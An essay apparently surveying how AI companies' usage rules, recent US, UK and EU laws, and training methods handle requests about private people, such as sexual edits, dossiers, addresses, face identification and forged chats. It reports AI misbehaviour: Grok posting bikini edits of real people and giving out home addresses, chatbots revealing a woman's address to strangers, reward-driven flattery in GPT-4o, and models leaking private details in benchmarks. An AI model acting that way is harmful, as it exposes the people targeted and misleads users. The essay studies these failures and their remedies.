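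But suppose he asks for a list of every place she mentions going, sorted by day of the week. The list seems to satisfy the rule because everything on it comes from the messages, but a list showing that she swims every Tuesday evening is much more useful to a stalker than thousands of unsorted messages. OpenAI overlooks that people are safer when information about them is unsorted.

An assistant should be as careful about extracting someone's routine from uploaded messages as it is about finding that routine online. It could still help a victim list the times her former partner came to her workplace, because the list would record past incidents rather than show where he will be next.

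### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 that mostly concerned teenagers. A bigger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

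OpenAI's summary of the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't mention the privacy rule, but it is too short to rule out changes to the rule's wording or examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. When explaining what root rules are for, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law, and less on physical harm, which Mowshowitz considers a change for the worse. Privacy and physical harm overlap for the target of a stalker, since a disclosed address can lead to an assault.

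Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. The Acme request also has an obvious answer, so it is of little help too.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on information from earlier conversations, files and tools. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it requires "contextual integrity", Nissenbaum's term. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

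That example is about protecting the user, but people also tell assistants about their relatives' pregnancies, debts and illnesses. If a man mentions his sister's miscarriage in March and asks for a birthday toast to her in June, the model should leave the miscarriage out for the same reason. KIberblick, which writes for IT professionals, advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of the assistant's memory. An office can adopt that policy, but someone who uses an assistant to talk through family problems can't easily follow it.

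Another addition tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the task. This could stop an agent from splitting the work on a forbidden dossier into harmless-looking searches for other agents to run. It would be less effective against Chen and colleagues' profiling software, because the researchers had divided the work themselves.

### What Anthropic forbids users to do

Anthropic's policy covers much of the conduct in the earlier cases. Users may not make non-consensual intimate images or tools for producing them, humiliate or harass people, or track someone's movements or online activity without consent. They may not impersonate real people to mislead others, although clearly disclosed parody and fiction are allowed.

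Users may not have a model score people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent. If Jane Doe's former boyfriend had used Claude, the reported "integrity score" alone would probably have broken this rule, whatever he planned to do with it.

The rules on finding information are less definite. Anthropic bars users from collecting private information without permission, and gives "non-public contact details" as an example. A home address in an online property register is arguably public, so this example may not cover it. OpenAI's rule applies to information that is already online, so it is stricter about addresses.

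The ban on dossiers applies when the user intends to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the target. A separate clause covers profiles built for sale or disclosure to others, but only when they support another prohibited use. Someone who compiles a dossier on an acquaintance out of curiosity may break neither rule, unless reading it counts as surveillance.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is stricter. Users may not have an agent compile profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", even without a harmful purpose. Agents also may not use face recognition websites or impersonate anyone, private or public, without consent.

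Stricter rules for agents make sense because agents remove the effort of searching, which might otherwise deter someone. But "personal circumstances" could include whether a person is married, which many people want to know before a date. Anthropic presents these rules as illustrations of its general policy, so it may not mean to forbid every such check. An example involving a date would make this clearer.

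### Judgement in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's instructions to Claude rely much more on judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on generating child sexual abuse material. For most other requests, it describes what Claude should weigh, including privacy, the value of information, the probability and severity of harm, and how much difference Claude's help would make.

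Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so the constitution suggests imagining the same message sent by a thousand different users and choosing the response that would be best across the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer. Others are worth answering even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

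Claude should usually draw a caricature of a colleague, since even an unkind one seldom does lasting harm. When a user asks Claude to find out where someone lives, the harm one dangerous user could do may outweigh the benefit to many honest ones, especially if Claude can offer the honest users another way to get what they need. If the user mentions a court order against them, the people likely to be asking are a different and much more dangerous group.

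The exercise has Claude consider a population of people instead of one stranger, which is easier to reason about. But Claude still has to guess who those people are. It may respond differently if it imagines one stalker among a thousand people asking for an address than if it imagines 50, and no published figure shows which is closer to the truth.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules for action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. The two companies differ less on privacy, because OpenAI also lets the model decide what is sensitive in context. The main difference there is that OpenAI has settled a few cases in advance, such as the mayor's personal phone number.

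Judgement works better in unforeseen cases, but it is easier to check whether a model has followed a specific rule. OpenAI argues that publishing a clear target for how a model should behave lets people tell whether its behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. If ChatGPT gives out a mayor's personal phone number, it has broken a rule. If Claude helps one user check a date's employment history and refuses another, both answers might be defensible, and the second user has no specific rule to cite in a complaint.

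### Google, xAI and Meta

The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI bars users from making non-consensual intimate images, tracking people without consent and impersonating someone to deceive. It also bars using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Separate guidelines describe what the Gemini app should avoid producing, but they are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's instructions.

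xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited violating a person's privacy and depicting a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner". A bikini picture isn't necessarily pornographic, so many of the edits Grok posted a year later may not have broken the second rule. X's ban on revealing clothing filled part of that gap in January 2026. The privacy rule did not stop Grok from giving out home addresses.

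Meta's rules for its downloadable Llama models prohibit collecting, disclosing or inferring private information about people without the legal right to do so. They also prohibit impersonating someone without consent. Meta can do little to enforce these rules when people run the models on their own computers.

Meta has been less open about its instructions for its own chatbot. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages on what the chatbot could produce. One suggested response to a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift was a picture of her holding an enormous fish. That would be a poor way to handle the same request about a classmate, because the assistant would still be making a picture of her for someone who wanted to see her undressed.

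### Naming people from their faces

Several companies have used a much simpler rule for face identification, under which the model doesn't name a person from their face, whoever asks.

In November 2021 Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would close its system for automatically recognising people in photographs and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The closure also removed friends' names from Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users.

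In 2023, OpenAI gave users of Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, early access to a model that could describe pictures. One of them, Jonathan Mosen, told The New York Times that the app had described people's faces in detail, then stopped and gave a message that the faces had been obscured for privacy reasons. OpenAI was concerned that the model could identify strangers, and trained it to refuse.

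Anthropic took the same approach in instructions it published in 2024, which told Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind", even when shown a celebrity. If a user said who was in a picture, Claude was allowed to discuss that person but not to confirm that the picture showed them. Otherwise, a user could upload a stranger's photograph and try names until Claude confirmed one.

The companies' published rules now differ:

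- Anthropic prohibits users from using its products for facial recognition, and its rules for agents extend this to outside face recognition websites.
- OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.
- Google's policy prohibits using biometrics without consent where the law requires it, which leaves more room in countries with weak privacy laws.
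- xAI's policy of January 2025 had no specific rule on face identification.
- Meta has brought back face matching for narrower purposes, such as finding scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures.

A flat rule against identifying people from their faces works well because it applies regardless of who is asking or why. It also doesn't depend on whether the person is famous, which models often got wrong in Cui and colleagues' study of 4chan. Naming a stranger is unusually powerful because a name can lead to almost everything else about them. In October 2024, two Harvard students combined camera glasses, a face search engine and a language model to find the names and addresses of people they passed. Their demonstration also shows that strangers can still be identified with other tools when one assistant refuses.

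Refusing to identify people in images mainly disadvantages blind users. A blind user who can't find out which colleague is in a photograph lacks information that everyone else in the office can see, while a sighted user who can't identify a stranger on a train loses nothing they would ordinarily have. Mosen argued that blind people should have the same access to visual information as sighted people.

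An exception for blind users would be hard to run. Users would have to prove a disability to use an ordinary feature, or the assistant would have to accept a claim anyone could make. A better option is to let users save labelled pictures of people they know, as Microsoft's Seeing AI app has done. The assistant could then recognise a friend without being able to name strangers. This wouldn't identify an actor in an unlabelled photograph, but the assistant can still use any caption and describe what the person looks like.

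The same kind of rule works for sexual edits of real people, but it would be too blunt for fake messages.

### Five requests compared

The table applies the companies' published rules to five requests. Their assistants may behave differently. "Silent" means the rules don't address the deciding point.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday caricature of a colleague | Allowed; silent on the colleague's consent | Allowed unless it humiliates or shames the colleague's body | Allowed unless it insults or harasses | Silent | Allowed unless it bullies |
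| Swimsuit edit of a classmate | Barred if realistic, misleading and without consent; silent on swimwear | Intimate images barred; silent on swimwear | Intimate images barred; silent on swimwear | Revealing edits of real people barred on X | Silent on swimwear |
| Fake chat with an ex | Barred if meant to deceive | Barred if misleading; disclosed fiction allowed | Barred if meant to deceive | Silent, unless illegal | Impersonation without consent barred |
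| Background check on a date | Private facts barred; silent on which facts a date may check | Barred if meant to harass or surveil; stricter for agents | Tracking barred; silent on a single check | Privacy violations barred but not defined | Private facts barred without a legal right |
| Neighbour's address | Barred in most cases, even if online | Non-public details barred; silent on public records | Silent, unless the law requires consent | Privacy violations barred but not defined | Barred without a legal right |

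The caricature is the easiest case, but caricatures exaggerate how people look, so Anthropic's rule against shaming people's bodies could lead an assistant to refuse requests it should accept. An assistant can exaggerate a colleague's big coffee cup or love of cycling instead of their weight.

The most serious gap concerns requests to edit a photo of a classmate to show them in a swimsuit. Companies clearly prohibit intimate images, but they don't say whether a bikini makes an image intimate. The classmate may also be under 18, and an assistant can't determine their age from a photo. It should refuse these requests even without a more precise definition.

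All the rules that apply to the fake chat, except xAI's, depend on deception or consent, and the assistant can't confirm either. If the assistant offers fictional details but the user insists on the former partner's real name and number, that insistence is a better reason to refuse than any rule about impersonation.

The rules give the least guidance on the background check. An assistant could reasonably check whether a date's name, job and photographs are consistent with public professional pages, without using face recognition. It should leave out the date's home address and relatives, which the user doesn't need to decide whether to meet in a café. Past violence is harder to handle, because it matters a great deal to the user's safety but a report about the wrong person could be defamatory. The assistant can explain how to search official court records and warn that different people can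 have the same name.

A user who asks for a neighbour's address may already know it, although the request looks like the clearest case for refusal. Someone returning a misdelivered parcel can see the house and only needs the postcode, which identifies a street or a small group of homes. If the neighbour has moved away, answering the same request would reveal a new address that the neighbour may have chosen not to share. OpenAI's rule lets context determine what is private, so the assistant can treat the two cases differently, but only if the user mentions the move.

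## What the law requires of users, platforms and toolmakers

A company can change its rules at any time, and its harshest penalty for a user is usually closing the account. Breaking the law can lead to fines or prison, but the newest laws cover only some of the requests that harm private people. The United States, Britain and the European Union have written detailed rules for sexual images of real people. Someone who compiles a dossier or forges a message mostly faces older laws on stalking, data protection, defamation and forgery.

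### Publishing and threatening under American law

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence for publishing such a fake is two years in prison. For a fake of a child it is three years, and prosecutors must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months if the image shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child.

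Consent must be "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", and free from fraud or coercion. Agreeing to the creation of an image or sending it to one person does not count as agreeing to its publication. A man whose girlfriend sent him a nude photograph therefore can't treat that as permission to post it.

The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine picture. It may not cover a crude or clearly labelled fake, although such a fake can still humiliate the woman it shows. The Act also uses a 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, which requires nudity or sexual activity, so it would not cover many of Grok's bikini edits.

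The Act does not make it an offence to ask for an image, or to make one and keep it. On 4chan's Adult Requests board, the supplier who posts a realistic fake could be guilty while the person who requested it is not. The Act doesn't define "publish", so a court may have to decide whether an assistant that sends a picture only to the user has published it. State laws may fill some of these gaps. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes criminal deepfake rules in almost every state (IAPP, 2026).

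The first person convicted under the Act appears to be James Strahler of Ohio, which has no specific deepfake law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 and sent one woman's colleagues fake sexual videos of her. He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 AI models on his phone, so a refusal from any one would have done little to stop him.

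Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Strahler received 15 years in September. The Act's maximum sentences are low, so the cyberstalking and the obscene images probably account for most of that time. The Act's criminal provisions took effect on 19 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), so they could cover only the last weeks of his campaign.

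### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and any service that regularly makes such images available. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies too. A second fake made from the same photograph is not an identical copy, so the person depicted has to find and report it separately.

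A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. Victims don't have to provide an identity document, which makes the process faster but leaves the platform unsure who is asking.

A chatbot that returns pictures only to the person who asked is probably not a covered platform, unless it regularly makes non-consensual images available. X clearly is one, and it was among the 15 companies that received a reminder from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them.

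The day after enforcement began, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC objected that the companies have no process for requesting removal. A company could meet that objection by adding a request form and still offer its nudification tool. The form would help a woman only if she discovered that the site was showing a picture of her.

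In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have sued anyone under the removal rules by early December, so courts have not yet settled how far the duty extends.

### Wrongful removals and free speech

Cole notes that free-speech advocates say the 48-hour deadline invites misuse and censorship. Platforms have a strong incentive to remove anything doubtful. Ignoring one valid request could cost a platform $53,088, while the Act protects it if it removes a lawful picture in good faith because the circumstances made the picture look unlawful.

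Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no way to contest its removal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. A stalker could pretend to be a woman who sells nude photographs of herself and request their removal one by one.

The Act's criminal ban on publishing intimate images has an exception for matters of public concern, but its requirement that platforms remove such images does not. A politician could therefore demand that a platform take down a real intimate picture that a newspaper had posted as evidence of misconduct.

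The main reply is that delay does more damage than a mistaken removal. People can copy an intimate image thousands of times in two days, while a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake. This argument is good when the picture shows a private individual, but much weaker for a news photograph removed the week before an election, because restoring it later may be useless.

Under the Act, the FTC can penalise platforms only for failing to "reasonably comply", so a platform should be able to reject an obviously false request. Congress could reduce the remaining risk without extending the deadline by letting people appeal while the picture stays hidden and by penalising anyone who knowingly files a false request.

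### Making and requesting images in Britain

Under English law, creating a fake intimate image can be a crime even if the maker never publishes it. Since 6 February 2026, the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has made it a crime to create such an image of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that the adult does. Whether the belief is reasonable depends partly on what the maker did to find out, so someone who merely assumed that his girlfriend wouldn't mind would have a weak defence.

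Asking for such an image is a separate crime, even if nobody makes it and wherever the person asked lives. Accepting someone's offer to make one can count as asking. An English user who requested a fake of a classmate on the 4chan board could be guilty even if, like many requesters there, he never got a reply. Both offences carry up to six months in prison, a fine, or both. Defendants who prove they had a reasonable excuse are not guilty.

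Under the law, a request is something a person directs to other people or makes available to them, so a prompt typed into a chatbot may not count as one. The user has probably committed the crime of creating the image if the assistant produces it, but may have committed no crime if the assistant refuses.

Older offences cover sharing or threatening to share intimate images. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026) explains that these images include deepfakes, and that courts can now order offenders to delete the images.

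According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), the UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again. The government memorandum *Crime and Policing Bill* (DSIT, 2026) states that the duty applies to search engines as well as sites where users post. The law firm DWF lists takedown processes among the parts of the Act already in force.

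The clause debated in April requires "proportionate systems and processes" for removing reported images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), so a platform with a sound system should have some protection if it occasionally makes a mistake. Before the Act passed, Digital Watch's *UK sets 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images* reported plans to fine platforms up to 10% of global revenue or block them in Britain. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) says individuals can also be criminally liable for failing to comply.

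Victims shouldn't have to report every copy themselves. Ofcom decided in its *Statement* (2026) to recommend that certain services use hash matching, the image-fingerprint technique behind StopNCII. In *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026), MLex expected the change to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved it.

### Bans on nudification tools

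Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also applies to toolmakers. Since 29 June, it has been a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer anything for generating fake intimate images, including software, electronic files and online services. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the accused was providing it for that purpose. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who knowingly allow their company to commit the offence are also guilty.

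An app advertised for undressing people easily meets the test. A general assistant with working safeguards probably does not, because its maker offers it for other purposes. If a company learned that thousands of users were undressing strangers and left the feature unchanged, it would be in a much weaker position.

Toolmakers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The Act doesn't list those steps. For an assistant, they would presumably include refusing sexual edits of real people, testing the filters before release and acting on complaints. The developer of an open-weight model would have to do more before release, because it can't add filters afterwards. A site that hosts other people's models isn't guilty if it didn't know what a file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

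The European Union has adopted a similar approach in a 2026 package of changes to its AI Act. The technology website Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the package bans nudifier applications from December 2026. The ban's effect depends heavily on whether "nudifier" means only an app built for the purpose or also an assistant that can do the same thing. The AI Act mainly binds companies and professional users, not individuals using AI in their private lives.

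Individuals in the EU will face criminal law instead. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing fake sexual images without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the American Act, this part of the directive does not cover an image that its maker never makes public.

In the United States, Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees that people should shun such apps but calls the ban hugely overbroad and clearly unconstitutional. Overbreadth is a real danger, because banning a tool for every sexual edit would also stop an adult performer from using it to alter pictures of herself. The British defence addresses this by depending on the steps taken to prevent use without consent.

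An American law against making images privately could also face a constitutional challenge. Cole reports that a federal appeals court panel ruled in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they don't depict a real child. That ruling doesn't settle whether a state could punish someone for making an image of a real woman, because such an image injures an identifiable person.

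The table compares the rules for fake images of adults.

| Act | United States, federal law | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image and keeping it | No specific offence | Up to six months | Left to member states |
| Asking someone to make it | No specific offence | Up to six months | Left to member states |
| Threatening to publish it | Up to 18 months | Up to two years | States must criminalise by June 2027 |
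| Publishing it | Up to two years | Up to two years, depending on intent | States must criminalise by June 2027 |
| Hosting it after a report | Removal within 48 hours | Removal within 48 hours | Prompt action, with no fixed deadline |
| Supplying the tool | No specific offence | Up to three years | Ban reported from December 2026 |

### Likeness beyond sexual images

A few laws protect a person's likeness whether or not the picture is sexual. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. People can sue someone who publishes their voice or likeness knowing the use was unauthorised. They can also sue the supplier of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses. The law makes exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and satire.

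A woman could use such a law against a bikini edit that is too mild to count as an intimate image. But she would have to identify whoever published it and pay for a lawsuit, and because the law focuses on financial loss and profits, it suits a singer better than someone who doesn't earn money from her likeness. The rule on tools also wouldn't cover a general assistant, since producing unauthorised likenesses is not the assistant's primary purpose.

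### Dossiers compiled from public records

No American federal law specifically forbids a private person from compiling a dossier from public records. The federal stalking law applies when someone uses the internet to pursue a person with intent to harass, intimidate or injure. There must be at least two acts, and the conduct must cause fear of serious injury or be of a kind that can be expected to cause substantial distress. Strahler's threats, which mentioned his victims' home addresses, fit that description. A single search for a former partner's address usually would not, even if it were the first step in a similar campaign.

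American privacy law offers little help before that point. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act restricts driver records, but not property records or old social media posts. California's general privacy law binds businesses above certain sizes and excludes information lawfully made available from government records, the source of many home addresses. The FTC can act against companies that treat people unfairly. Its letter to the nudification sites cites a 2018 case in which it alleged that a company had broken the law by disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without consent. That power does not extend to a former partner who keeps a folder of notes.

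European data protection law also covers public information, so a company needs a legal basis for collecting someone's address even if anyone can look it up. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, so it might not apply to a man who keeps a private file on his former girlfriend. The company whose agent compiled the file could not rely on his exemption, and he would probably lose it himself if he posted the file publicly.

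The woman can ask a company to correct a false address or stop using her data, and the company may have to show why its interests outweigh hers. These rights are useful against a people-search site that she can find by searching for her own name, but much less useful against an assistant that collects the facts afresh for one user and shows her nothing.

Several laws can apply once someone publishes the dossier to cause harm. The EU's 2024 directive requires states to criminalise publishing personal data without consent in order to incite others to cause physical or serious psychological injury. James Florence used chatbots that gave strangers a woman's address and invited them over, which resembles the conduct this rule describes. The rule would not cover a stalker who kept the address to himself.

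### Forged messages

Forgery law can apply before anyone has been deceived. In England, it is a crime to make a false document intending that someone will accept it as genuine and act on it to somebody's disadvantage. Documents include information stored electronically, so the offence probably covers a fake screenshot. New York has a similar offence that requires intent to defraud, deceive or injure. Someone who fakes a text "from my ex" to show a judge has that intent, unlike a film crew making a prop.

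A defamation claim generally requires a false and damaging statement to reach someone other than the person it is about. If a man sends his former wife's employer a fake text in which she admits to stealing, she can sue him, but if he sends it only to her, she usually can't. She also has no defamation claim over an accurate dossier, since truth is a defence. Under *Gertz*, private plaintiffs in the United States have an easier case than public figures, but they still have to find the person responsible and pay a lawyer.

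England's harassment law lists publishing material that purports to come from another person as an example of stalking, if the conduct is repeated and amounts to harassment. A person who gives the police a forged message may also be guilty of making a false report, and courts can punish parties who submit fake evidence.

Investigators still have to prove who made the message, which nobody has publicly done in Melissa Sims's case. An AI assistant's logs might prove it, but only if investigators know which operator to ask and that operator has kept the logs.

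Lawmakers could ban tools for building dossiers or faking chats, as Britain has done with nudification tools. Such a ban would be much harder to draft than Britain's, because a law broad enough to stop a stalker's search agent would probably also stop a reporter's.

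## Training a model to judge these requests

Lawmakers have to define in general terms how a stalker's search agent differs from a reporter's, but developers can show a model thousands of cases. To train a model to follow a written rule, developers have to turn the rule into examples and scores, and the model can learn something they didn't intend from either.

### From a written rule to behaviour

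Training a model to follow a rule often starts with people or another model writing good replies to a range of requests. Training then adjusts the model until it tends to produce similar replies. An example might pair a request for a stranger's phone number with a polite refusal. But the model may learn the wrong pattern from the examples and refuse any request that contains the words "phone number", including a request for a restaurant's.

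The model then usually writes several replies to a request, and people, or a second model that predicts people's preferences, rate them. Reinforcement learning makes the highly rated replies more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at OpenAI that divides a policy into clauses to give more detailed feedback. One clause might prohibit giving a home address, and another might prohibit accusing the user of stalking.

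Training on scores can also lead a model to break the written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery. OpenAI said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Such ratings are an especially poor guide to requests about other people, because the person the request is about can't rate the answer. A man who gets his former partner's address, for example, may well give a thumbs-up.

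A third method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about the rule before it answers. Yuan and colleagues explain that developers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and tell it to consult the policy first. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The developers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the policy out of the request, so the model must learn to apply it from memory. This should help with requests that no example covers, because the model has learned the reasoning as well as the answers.

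OpenAI acknowledges that this is not a complete solution. Training can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, if former partners appear in the training examples only in cases of stalking, the model may learn to refuse whenever a user mentions one. It would then refuse to help a woman who wants to report her former partner.

### OpenAI's shift to the safest useful answer

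OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting fireworks. The model o3 fully answered one version but refused another that asked for the same information in words that sounded more like a plan. A model that judged address requests this way might help a stalker who asked politely and refuse a process server who was blunt.

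OpenAI introduced "safe-completion" training with GPT-5, which focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving limited help that leaves out the dangerous details, and refusing with a brief explanation and suggested alternatives. The model should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

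During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can count as helpful without doing what the user asked if it offers another way to reach the same goal.

Suppose a user wants to find an old school friend who is a private individual. The scores below are invented to show how the reward works.

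| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the friend's home address | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Names the friend's town and employer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Offers to draft a message and suggests a mutual contact who could pass it on | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a serious violation. If the scores were averaged instead, giving out the address would get a reward of 0.5, almost as much as the 0.55 for the bare refusal.

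The third row shows a remaining weakness in which a partly unsafe answer still earns more than a bare refusal. That may be acceptable for fireworks, where a vaguer answer is usually less dangerous, but it is less acceptable for profiles of private individuals, because a former partner who learns only a woman's employer can wait outside her office. The safety grader would have to score such an answer close to zero.

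The friend can ignore the drafted message, as they could a letter forwarded by a motor vehicle department. The mutual contact may also know that the friend moved away to escape the user, and can decline to pass the message on.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts, including some about locating people or disclosing their private details. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points when it was malicious. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer when intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found its answers more helpful in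 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The evidence is weaker for requests about private people. More than half the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, the only topic the human reviewers judged. In the comparison of the two smaller versions, safety improved more for illicit behaviour and hate speech than for private information.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to steer a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. This approach would suit requests to undress someone in a photograph, where even a partial version of the picture is unacceptable but the model could still give a useful reply.

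### Rewarding appropriate disclosure

Contextual integrity gives developers a more specific target than general safety. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of personal facts and trained them to use only those the task needed. To book an event, for instance, an assistant should pass on a name, a date and the number of guests, but not the customer's medical history.

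*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes how GPT-4 produced the examples in three stages. Each example began with a random combination of a setting such as email, a domain such as healthcare or family, and a principle of confidentiality, proportionality or consent. GPT-4 expanded this into a short scenario that named the sender, recipient and subject and listed which types of information were needed and which were inappropriate. It then wrote a realistic request with invented details and marked keywords that software could look for in an answer. The researchers used 590 of the resulting 729 examples for training, 66 to choose the best version of each model and 73 for the final test.

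The model first had to consider whether sharing each fact was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and then write its answer. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Otherwise, the reward was:

*share of the needed keywords included − share of the inappropriate keywords included*

Suppose a task has four needed keywords and two inappropriate ones. An answer with all four needed keywords and no inappropriate ones scores 1. If it also includes one inappropriate keyword, it scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. An answer with all six keywords or none of them scores 0. For each request, the model wrote a group of answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

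This reward discourages models from sharing everything or nothing instead of judging each fact, a failure that instructions alone can cause. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which models told to protect privacy failed in this way.

The reward is easy to check but crude, as Lan acknowledges. It could miss a disclosure in different words, such as "she's expecting" when the keyword is "pregnant". It also treats all inappropriate facts in a task as equally serious, so it would penalize revealing someone's shoe size as much as revealing an HIV diagnosis.

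After training, all six models gave a higher share of answers that included every needed fact and no inappropriate one on the researchers' own test. Mistral 7B improved most, from 24.5% to 73.4%, while Qwen2.5 7B rose from 29.7% to 48.4%. Two models became slightly more likely to omit a needed fact.

#### Results on PrivacyLens

The researchers then used PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's request with tools such as email. Another model judges whether the agent's final action reveals sensitive information and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 3. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*. For the "reasoning prompt" results, the researchers prompted the model to consider contextual integrity, without extra training.

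| Model | Leakage, original | Leakage, reasoning prompt | Leakage, after training | Helpfulness, original | Helpfulness, reasoning prompt | Helpfulness, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

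Training reduced leakage by about a third in three of the four models, with little change in helpfulness. For Mistral 7B, the prompt reduced leakage slightly more than training did, but made the model much less helpful. The gains from training are encouraging because PrivacyLens has longer contexts than the training examples and involves detailed tool use.

Training did not reduce Llama 3.1 8B's overall leakage rate, which was originally low partly because the model often failed to do what the user wanted. Lan reports that leakage among its helpful answers fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

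Even after training, the other three models leaked information in about a third of cases. All four are small and old, so stronger models may leak less before training. An external check may also help. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker, which lists each flow of information in a planned action and decides whether to allow it, reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%.

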